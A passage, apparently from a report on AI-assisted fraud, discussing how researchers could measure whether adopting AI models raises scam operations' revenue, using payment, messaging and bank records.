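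A real comparison would need far more payers, because chance could easily produce a 9% difference with numbers this small. The people contacted would also have to be comparable. If group A used the model to contact a longer list of less promising people, the loss per person contacted could fall even if the model made each of them more likely to pay. Comparing people from the same purchased contact list would help.

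Even then, the result would measure the overall effect of adopting the model, including its speed and fluency. To isolate personalization, researchers would also need records showing which targets the model had details about, and whether the group had collected those details only because the target was already paying.

Chainalysis could start by using the payments it already tracks to compare each operation's revenue before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor. This would control for lasting differences between large and small groups, although a group might buy AI tools because it was already expanding. A blockchain records only payments, however. Messaging platforms have records of attempts and replies, and banks and exchanges have records of payments, but they would have to link these records to follow one target from the first message to the last transfer. A fraud organization's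 own files may already contain the attempts, replies and payments.
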